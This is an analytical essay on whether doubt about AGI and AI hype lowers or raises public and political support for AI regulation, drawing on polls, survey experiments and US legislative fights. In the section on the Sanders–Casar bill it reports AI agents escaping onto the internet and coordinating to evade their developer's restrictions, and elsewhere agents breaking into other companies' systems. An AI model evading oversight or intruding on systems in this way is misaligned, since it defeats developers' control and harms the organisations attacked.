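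If disbelief works by reducing fear of future AI, the text denying AGI should lower support for a pause but not for the deepfake rule. If support for everything falls, the text has probably made AI in general seem less important. Support for the deepfake rule could even rise if people shift their attention from the future to the present. An experiment with more than 10,000 participants, covered in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, tested the opposite concern, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Support for the ban is harder to predict, since someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible might see a ban as pointless or as harmless.

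Experiments can still detect changes in support for regulation, even though support is already high. In September 2026, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support at 86% leaves little room for a text predicting AGI to raise it, but plenty for a text denying AGI to lower it.

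*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who answered questions before and after a Harvard event about AI and extinction. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93%, so it had little room to rise, and it reached 96%. The attendees chose to come and there was no control group, so the results can't show how the general public would react. Asking people how strongly they support a measure, instead of just whether they support it, would leave more room for change in both directions.

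The experiment would have to be large. If the text lowered perceived risk by 0.3 SD and each SD of perceived risk changed support by 0.2 SD, as the environmental experiment suggests, support would fall by 0.06 SD. Reliably detecting a drop that small would take about 4,400 people per group, or about 13,000 in all, slightly more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

An experiment with a stronger treatment would need fewer participants. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single conversation with an openly persuasive AI assistant moved people's views on a policy by 0.36 SD. An assistant that argued only about AGI, rather than about the policy itself, would probably change policy views less. But if a conversation lowered perceived risk by 0.6 SD rather than 0.3, about 1,100 people per group would be enough.

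Researchers could then estimate the effect of a complete change of mind. Suppose the text raised people's average estimate of the chance that AGI never comes from 20% to 35%, and support for a pause fell by 1.5 percentage points. If each added point of disbelief lowered support by the same amount, going from certainty that AGI will come to certainty that it won't would lower support by 10 points (1.5 × 100/15), though this extrapolates far beyond the measured change. A second round of questions two months later, again with thousands of people per group, would show whether the new disbelief and any change in support had lasted.

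## Calling AI hype: less fear, less trust in companies

Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has one reason to want less regulation and another to want more. If models are much weaker than companies claim, they are less likely to help anyone build a weapon or to escape human control. But a company that exaggerates what its products can do may also exaggerate how safe they are, which is a good reason not to let it evaluate the results of its own safety tests.

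Whether a sceptic's lower fear or lower trust in companies matters more depends on how far each falls. No survey has tracked this in people who call AI hype, but the 2023 American survey used in the regression on slowing and banning AI measured both, so its results allow a rough comparison.

### How much less fear would cancel the distrust

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, one SD less perceived risk goes with 0.49 SD less support for slowing AI. One SD less trust in AI companies goes with 0.14 SD more support, and one SD less trust in AI technologies with 0.18 SD more. Imagine a hype sceptic who is one SD below average on both kinds of trust, *r* SDs below average on perceived risk, and average on everything else. The sceptic's predicted support for slowing AI, compared with the average person's, is

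0.14 + 0.18 − 0.49*r*

This is zero when *r* is about 0.65. Until then, the sceptic supports slowing AI at least as much as the average person.

The margin is much smaller for bans. Trust in companies has no clear link with support for bans, so only distrust of the technology counts. The formula becomes 0.16 − 0.59*r*, which reaches zero when *r* is about 0.27.

| | Slowing AI | Bans |
|---|---|---|
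| Extra support that goes with distrust | 0.32 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Drop in perceived risk that cancels it | 0.65 SD | 0.27 SD |
| The same drop on the survey's 7-point scale | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Drop that cancels it if trust in government is also one SD lower | 0.33 SD | 0.07 SD |

The last row matters because people who distrust AI companies also tend to have less faith in governments' ability to regulate AI (the two kinds of trust correlate at 0.50). A sceptic who trusts neither has little reason to support regulation.

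Suppose the sceptic gives extinction the lowest possible score but is as worried as the average person about the survey's other three harms. Their perceived risk is then 0.44 SD below average. If they have average trust in government, their predicted support is 0.10 SD above average for slowing AI and 0.10 SD below average for bans. Dismissing extinction as hype could therefore raise a person's support for one policy and lower it for the other.

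In the survey, people with less trust in AI companies or the technology saw more risk (the correlations with perceived risk were −0.39 and −0.43). Together, those correlations suggest that someone one SD below average on both kinds of trust would typically be about 0.5 SD above average on perceived risk. Most distrustful people seem to think AI is dangerous and in the wrong hands. A hype sceptic who distrusts the companies because they think the danger is invented would be unusual among them.

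The survey's trust questions are also an imperfect measure of hype scepticism. None of the three questions about companies is about whether their claims are honest. One is about whether the creators of AI put safety over profits, and another is about whether they can control all current and future versions of it. A hype sceptic might well say that companies can control their AI because there isn't much to control, and that answer would raise the sceptic's trust score. The questions about trusting chatbots and language models fit better, since someone who thinks these products are unreliable will probably say so.

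The example describes associations, so it does not predict the effect of persuasion. If a campaign convinced the public that AI companies lie about their products, support for slowing AI might rise more than the regression implies, or not at all.

### Polls on hype and the AI bubble

Pollsters have asked about an AI bubble more directly than about hype. In February 2026, 54% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that companies were investing too much in AI, while 22% thought the amount was right and 4% thought it was too little. *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a poll in which nearly 55% of respondents were "very concerned" about the financial threat of a bubble.

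These answers about a bubble are weak evidence of hype scepticism, because someone can think AI investments are overpriced without doubting AI's abilities. Victorian railways, for example, kept running even though investors in them lost fortunes.

No poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published breakdown of support for regulation by whether people think AI is overhyped or a bubble. A poll's totals sometimes limit what that breakdown could be, but for YouGov's spring 2026 poll the possible range is too wide to be useful. YouGov let people choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI. 38% chose "skeptical", and 75% wanted more regulation. At least 13% must therefore have done both (38 + 75 − 100), so support for more regulation among the sceptical was somewhere between 34% and 100%.

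"Skeptical" is also ambiguous, since it could mean doubting that AI works or doubting that it is good for people. In the same poll, 88% expected AI to affect society "some" or "a lot", so at least two thirds of the people who called themselves skeptical expected this too. These people differ from the small Swedish group that expects little of AI.

In March 2026, 76% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they could trust information generated by AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Because both shares are so high, at least half of all respondents must have given both answers, which means at least 66% of those who doubted AI's reliability wanted the government to do more. The totals don't show whether doubters were more likely than other people to want this.

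The poll breaks down some answers by how much people said they knew about AI. Among those who said they knew "hardly anything", 44% hardly ever trusted information from AI, compared with 20% to 25% in the groups that said they knew more. The "hardly anything" group was also the least worried: 70% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 79% to 83% in the other groups. This fits the idea that a low opinion of AI reduces fear of it. But people who know little about AI may worry less because they think about it less, and the tables don't show whether the distrustful people in this group were the unworried ones.

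By September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to another Quinnipiac University Poll. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards, so at least 81% of the people who distrusted the leaders must have supported the standards. And 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% of all respondents both distrusted the leaders and had this concern.

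People can distrust AI leaders and still share the fears they express. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that their technology could destroy humanity. This may be because a warning about one's own product sounds like an admission, which people tend to believe. A hype sceptic would say that this is why the warnings are such effective advertising.

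The nearest published cross-table concerns how good or bad people expect AI's effects to be. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a research firm surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. The share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI was:

- 83% among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative
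- 57% among those who expected it to be equally positive and negative
- 43% among those who expected it to be very positive

The last group was only 7% of the sample, or about 90 people, so its margin of error is at least 10 points. The pattern is still clear enough to show that pessimists are more likely to want more regulation. It is harder to infer hype sceptics' views from the table, because someone who thinks AI will fizzle out could expect a very negative impact from a financial crash, or a mixed one because little will change.

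Believing that AI is a bubble can also be a reason to support limits on it. Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against new data centres, argues that if a bubble bursts, communities will have to pay for "stranded assets". A moratorium on new data centres would also slow the development of more capable models, so people who fear AGI and people who think it is a sales pitch could campaign for the same measure.

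The number of people who share Finn's reason is unknown. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, but the pollsters offered only these reasons.

### The distraction argument

Some critics think that warnings of extinction are harmful as well as exaggerated. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that replies to the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Sinha's objection to the language of superintelligence is similar. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

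1. Talk of human extinction from AI is hype.
2. The public and legislators have limited attention for AI, so attention to one danger leaves less for others.
3. Talk of extinction therefore takes attention from present harms, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography.
4. This serves AI companies, which avoid rules on the products they sell now and get to present those products as immensely powerful.

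In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that such talk is hype. He criticises two 2025 publications that predict superintelligence will destroy humanity or make it obsolete, and examines each step in their reasoning: that AI will rapidly improve itself, that this will produce superintelligence, and that the superintelligence will be lethal because its goals differ from ours.

Talk of extinction can distract legislators from other problems even if it isn't hype, because a true warning takes up as much of their time as a false one. But whether the warning is true affects whether the distraction is a mistake. If AI has a serious chance of killing everyone, it may be worth spending less time on deepfakes, and a critic who wants to show otherwise has to argue about the danger itself.

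The claim about limited attention is the weakest part. Time in any one hearing is limited, but legislators can hold more hearings on AI, and worry about extinction could bring in people who then learn about biased hiring software. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to immediate harms has not fallen as talk of extinction has spread, and in some cases has grown. It concludes that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported".

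That evidence is not conclusive either. Both topics could have grown because ChatGPT made people think about AI, and present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the question contested and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented social, economic and environmental harms.

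The distraction argument is also in some tension with campaigners' experience. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily relate extinction to their own lives. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If warnings of extinction leave most people unmoved, those warnings probably take up little of the public's attention, though they could still take up a lot of attention in a ministry or a foundation.

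Warning that AI is dangerous is a risky way for companies to market it, because frightened people may want to restrict it. The heads of AI companies were among those who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, and calling a product dangerous does imply that it is powerful. But in September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A company whose main aim was to avoid regulation would have safer ways to advertise.

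Someone who accepts the whole argument has a reason to prioritize rules on current uses of AI, and perhaps to oppose putting political effort into a superintelligence ban. They have no reason to want less regulation overall, although some officials cite hype to justify it.

### What headlines about extinction do to concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the main test of the distraction argument on the public. Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants from Prolific, 9,300 American and 1,500 British. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about the existential risks of AI, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth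 group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have rated immediate harms lower than the group that read nothing.

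The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The last column therefore uses their results corrected for multiple testing.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
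| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed (p = 0.051) |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the third study, participants in all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms.

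One result does favour the distraction argument. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi tried to repeat this in a third study with a larger sample and found a small rise. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the third study makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. However, the second study differed from the third in that half its participants were British and each person rated only one harm of each kind rather than all of them.

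In the first study, reading about extinction also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms, perhaps because a technology that could end the world sounds capable of anything. If that is right, convincing people that extinction is hype could make them slightly less worried about present harms, the opposite of what critics of extinction talk want. This is only an inference, because the effect was weaker in the third study and none of the experiments included a text debunking the warnings.

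The experiments don't settle the political version of the argument. Participants read a few headlines once, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. Rating scales are also a poor test of whether attention is limited, because they let people be very concerned about everything, whereas a legislator with time for one bill this year has to choose. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones, which is more cautious than the paper's title.

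Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank harms and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second study they measured support for AI governance policies. These outcomes are closer to a choice between priorities than the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, but the main article reports only the ratings. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether headlines about extinction changed what people wanted governments to do.

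To test the claim about legislators, researchers would need different data, such as the hours committees spent on each kind of harm, or the bills they dropped, before and after prominent warnings of extinction. They would also need to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the new AI models that prompted them.

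## Sceptics and believers in fights over AI laws

A bill can pass without its supporters agreeing on why they support it. People who doubt AGI could therefore campaign with people who fear it, against them, or with them on only some bills. Public fights over laws provide evidence that surveys mostly lack, because the people involved usually state both what they want and why. However, their stated reasons can be tactical, especially when money or votes are at stake.

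### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, could accept a list of rights without settling where rights come from.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed incompletely theorised agreements for AI policy, in which people support the same measure without settling their deeper disagreements. They were worried about a "fuzzy split" between researchers who focus on near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and those who focus on what much more advanced AI might do. They think such an agreement makes sense when the underlying disagreement is hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent.

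The dispute over whether AGI is possible is certainly hard to resolve. Whether action is urgent is more contentious, since someone who thinks AI is mostly hype may see no need to hurry. Stix and Maas admit that recommending such agreements already assumes some urgency.

Stix and Maas use history to show why cooperation matters. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems largely agreed on concrete policy goals, and their work helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers argued bitterly in public in 2003 and missed a chance to promote political engagement with responsible development. Stix and Maas fear that policymakers who see AI experts quarrelling will treat them as rival interest groups.

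These agreements can also fail. Partners who have never examined their differences may not know where their agreement ends, so a new development in AI can suddenly break it. They may settle early on one policy when more argument would have led them all to prefer another. Or they may agree only on something vague, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which anyone can endorse because it requires no specific action. Agreeing on a certification scheme with named safety tests is more useful.

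People who expect AGI soon and people who think it is impossible can both want outside tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. But a permanent ban on superintelligence has no obvious benefit for someone who thinks AGI is impossible. If beliefs about AGI shape coalitions, doubters and believers should stay allied on imposing duties on AI developers but disagree about halting or banning development.

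### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over violations.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who fear losing control of advanced AI, supported SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. So did Gary Marcus, who doubted that language models would lead to AGI, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members had more immediate worries about AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who thought AGI was decades away, also opposed it and wanted to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Another opponent was Yann LeCun,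 then Meta's chief AI scientist, who dismissed fears of extinction and doubted that language models would reach human-level intelligence.

Marcus and LeCun had similar doubts about language models but took opposite sides on the bill, so those doubts can't explain their disagreement. Marcus distrusts AI companies, while LeCun worked for one and argued that the bill would hurt developers who release their models openly.

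Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His argument supported regulating more models. He said a law covering only the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's 2025 report recommended greater transparency, and the legislature followed with SB 53, the law on safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. It includes whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster, which gave people with little interest in catastrophic risk other reasons to support it.

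*GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an August 2025 issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, describes some of the lobbying. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, urged Newsom to oppose five AI bills, including SB 53. OpenAI wrote to him suggesting that California treat the company as complying with state law because it had signed the European Union's code of practice, among other agreements. OpenAI was objecting to duplicated rules, which would be equally burdensome whether or not AGI was coming.

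The lobbying coincided with growing doubt about AGI. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and *Transformer* warned that preparing for transformative AI would now seem less urgent. Newsom still signed SB 53 the next month. The bill was already well advanced, so this is only weak evidence about how such doubt affects legislation, but it shows that a legislature can impose duties on AI developers while confidence in AGI is falling.

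### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because some senators who had supported a moratorium voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

Opponents of the freeze had different reasons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that AI was advancing too quickly for a ten-year freeze. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children, and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Forty state attorneys general defended laws on matters such as deepfakes and deceptive practices.

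The AI Now Institute also opposed the moratorium, and one of its directors testified against it in the House. Its view of AGI is nearly the opposite of Amodei's. In a chapter on what it calls the mythology of AGI, it argues that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about how AI affects society. The institute could still oppose the moratorium to protect rules on current products, while Amodei could oppose it to leave room for rules on much more powerful ones.

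This is the clearest case here of an incompletely theorised agreement, but it was also easy to reach because nobody had to agree on which laws the states should pass. A coalition seeking a federal law to replace the state laws would have had to choose between discrimination, deepfakes and catastrophic risk, or cover all three.

Supporters of the moratorium tried again in late 2025 but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States continued to legislate, and New York and Illinois joined California in regulating the developers of advanced models. Trump issued a fuller order on AI in June 2026, more than 16 months after he revoked his predecessor's, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story. Cappelletti reported that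 Congress had still done little to rein in the industry by September.

Some people who wanted federal rules to override state ones still opposed weak rules. Dean Ball, who had just left his job as a White House AI adviser, said in an interview quoted by Transformer that it would be "complete insanity" to shield companies from state rules and liability merely for publishing documents about their models.

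Ball also said the Biden administration had often given him the impression that people worried about catastrophe were "useful idiots" for others who wanted to insert a political agenda into AI systems. Whether or not that's fair, allies who agree on a measure but not on its purpose run the risk that one of them will end up controlling how officials apply it.

### Officials who said imminent AGI had been disproved

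The disappointment over GPT-5 gave opponents of AI alarm a new argument. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made it in a long post on X, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Doomers predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence.
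2. If they were right, one model should be pulling away from the rest.
3. Instead, the leading models perform about equally well, keep overtaking one another, and are becoming more specialised.
4. So the predictions of a rapid take-off were wrong.

The third step was a fair description of the industry in 2025, but it is an argument only against a take-off led by one company. Several companies could reach AGI within months of each other, and close competition might make them hurry. Sacks did say that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

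His post doesn't oppose any specific rule. He comes closest when he warns that corporate and state power could combine to turn "Trust & Safety" work into censorship, which is a reason to fear strict government oversight of AI even if AGI arrives next year. He was also sceptical of nearer dangers, writing that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, countered that evidence of AI disrupting the job market was already emerging, including a survey that found a jump in layoffs in July.

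Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quoted the post in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025). He replied that GPT-5 might be grounds for ruling out AGI within six months or a year, but complained that people were using that narrow point to make policy as if AGI would not arrive for decades.

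Krishnan doesn't mention any law in his post, so the link between his forecast and government policy is Mowshowitz's interpretation. That interpretation is plausible, because the administration opposed strict rules and it is hard to see what else imminent AGI could have been a distraction from. But neither official said that AGI was impossible, which is a much stronger claim than that it is not imminent.

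The administration's later arguments depended less on forecasts. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Sacks linked the "doomer" mindset and calls for more safety rules to the danger of losing the AI race. By September, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the heads of several AI companies were asking for more oversight. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election season and to the threat from open-source AI.

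Within about a year, Sacks had cited failed predictions, competition with China and political manipulation as reasons not to be alarmed. People often have several reasons for one view, but if his position had depended mainly on AGI being far away, the advances of 2026 should have weakened it. Its persistence suggests that he held it on other grounds and used the failed predictions as a convenient argument.

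### A hoax and a prize

President Trump's position is even harder to explain by disbelief in AGI. On September 14, 2026, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to ABC News. Critics of hype explain such calls by saying that the warnings make the product sound powerful. Trump instead concluded that there was a conspiracy and that only China was happy about it.

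Eight days later, Trump told the United Nations that he preferred the word "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also reports that he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He evidently thinks superintelligence is real enough to race for, though he called the danger a hoax.

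In November Trump sounded more open to regulation. Asked on CBS whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, he said the dangers were manageable and he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, provided they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept.

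On September 13, the day before he called the danger a hoax, Trump warned against slowing AI down but did not oppose some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). By November he had roughly returned to that position, so he had changed his mind less than it seemed.

Local officials' support for AI regulation may also depend more on party than on forecasts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected similar risks and benefits from AI over the coming decades but differed on what to do about them. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI should be regulated.

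If only expectations mattered, similar expectations should have produced similar support. The gap between the parties also halved in a year, from 32 points to 16, as Republican support rose from 43%. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so officials may have been reacting to a product they could try. Hatz and colleagues asked about effects such as surveillance and unemployment rather than AGI, so their results can't show whether officials who doubted AGI were less supportive.

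### Doubters who want more rules

Sacks took GPT-5's release as a reason to relax, but others saw it as an argument for oversight whether or not AGI is near. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* asks Congress to treat AI hype "like any other claim that can move markets". The writer adds that if the sceptics are wrong and OpenAI really is close to AGI, that would be "even more alarming", because a company that couldn't manage a product launch would be in charge of an extremely powerful technology.

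Believers in AGI have also accused companies of encouraging doubt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company knew how to build AGI, but later that year he called it "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that playing down AGI was a way to avoid regulation, and that it was smarter for companies to discuss it privately with their investors. Goldman (2025) reports his comments in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, and notes that Ng and Sacks were calling AGI "overhyped" at the time.

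The AI Now Institute thinks that talking about AGI helps companies, while Tegmark thinks that refusing to talk about it helps them. Both could be right if companies say different things to different audiences. A rule against telling investors one thing and regulators another would appeal to both sides, and nobody would have to settle which statement was true.

A person can doubt AGI and still accept most of the believers' case for regulation. In a comment on Zvi's post, Thane Ruthenis wrote that he was surer than ever that large language models would not become AGI, but he gave about a 20% chance to a group of outcomes that included their becoming a transformative technology or killing everyone. He asked whether policy should be the same if the models were dangerous without being truly intelligent, and answered, "To a large extent, yes."

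### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

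The list of signatories shows that a call for a ban can unite people with very different politics. Signing didn't require anyone to give a timeline, so the list doesn't show whether such a call can also unite people who disagree about when superintelligence might arrive. Some signatories may think it is decades away, or may have signed to make a point about the power of technology companies.

The bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026 was a harder test because it included penalties and definitions. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

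Much of the sponsors' case was about AI that already exists. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also lists past promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards were inadequate, and accuses the companies of failing to follow through. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI was less regulated than "the average food truck". Someone who thinks AGI is impossible could agree with all of this, but these arguments make a stronger case for safety rules or a pause than for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

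In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the bill on the day it was announced. He says the United States certainly needs an AI agency and may need a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, but he thinks a permanent ban by the United States alone is too broad and would leave the country behind. He calls the bill naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, and worries that authoritarians could game the rules. He also says it focuses too much on hypothetical future dangers and too little on current ones.

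Only his complaint about hypothetical dangers sounds like doubt about advanced AI. He also worries about falling behind, which would matter only if research into superhuman AI could produce something worth having. So the best-known sceptic to oppose the ban did so mostly for reasons that a believer in AGI could share.

Marcus also suggested an alternative, using language from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a believer in AGI. Aguirre had proposed that companies be allowed to build AI with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing a capable independent authority that they could control it. Marcus recommended this language to Sanders and Casar because it would set a strict standard for companies to meet, instead of a ban that only Congress could lift. He and Aguirre have very different views of AI, but both could accept a halt that ends when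 developers meet a condition.

Believers also split over the bill. According to Cappelletti, an OpenAI safety researcher endorsed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and a Google DeepMind engineer endorsed it because he thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

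### What the ban would do to existing AI

Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence could affect AI development even if sceptics are right that superintelligence is impossible, because it also forbids systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that current models already have some of these traits.

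One such trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so *Reason* infers that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are already developing. It also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

These provisions could raise or lower a doubter's support. Someone who thinks AI is a useful tool would lose access to it, while someone who fears AI-assisted weapons might welcome the rule.

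In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. It could be harder to persuade people who doubt AGI to support this ban than to support rules on weapons or hacking, because the case for the ban depends mainly on one theory of how AI could get out of control.

Supporters of a milder bill need to agree on much less. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their proposal, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. Sceptics and believers could easily support that together, though companies would be free to ignore the guidelines.

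Proposals for a halt can also unite people with different concerns about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in March 2026 to pause the construction of AI data centres. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, Sanders emphasises the future of humanity, while Ocasio-Cortez emphasises surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills, which would still be reasons for a pause if AI never improved again.

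### Counting the cases

The table compares these cases with the prediction that sceptics and believers will stay allied on developers' duties but split over halts and bans. The fight over the moratorium on state laws counts as a test of rules in general, because the moratorium threatened both rules on present uses of AI and duties on developers.

| Case | Type of measure | What happened | Does it fit? |
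|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Developer duties | Doubters took both sides | No |
| SB 53, 2025 | Developer duties | It passed, but the recorded objections were not about AGI | Unclear |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Blocking state rules | Doubters and believers opposed it together | Yes |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Ban | A broad coalition signed without giving timelines | Unclear |
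| Data centre bill, 2026 | Halt | Its sponsors gave different reasons for one pause | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Pause and ban | Marcus opposed the permanent ban, but some believers also held back | Partly |

Two cases fit at least partly, two don't, and two are unclear. Others could reasonably score them differently. For example, if Ocasio-Cortez expects AGI soon, the data centre bill shows only that believers can have different priorities.

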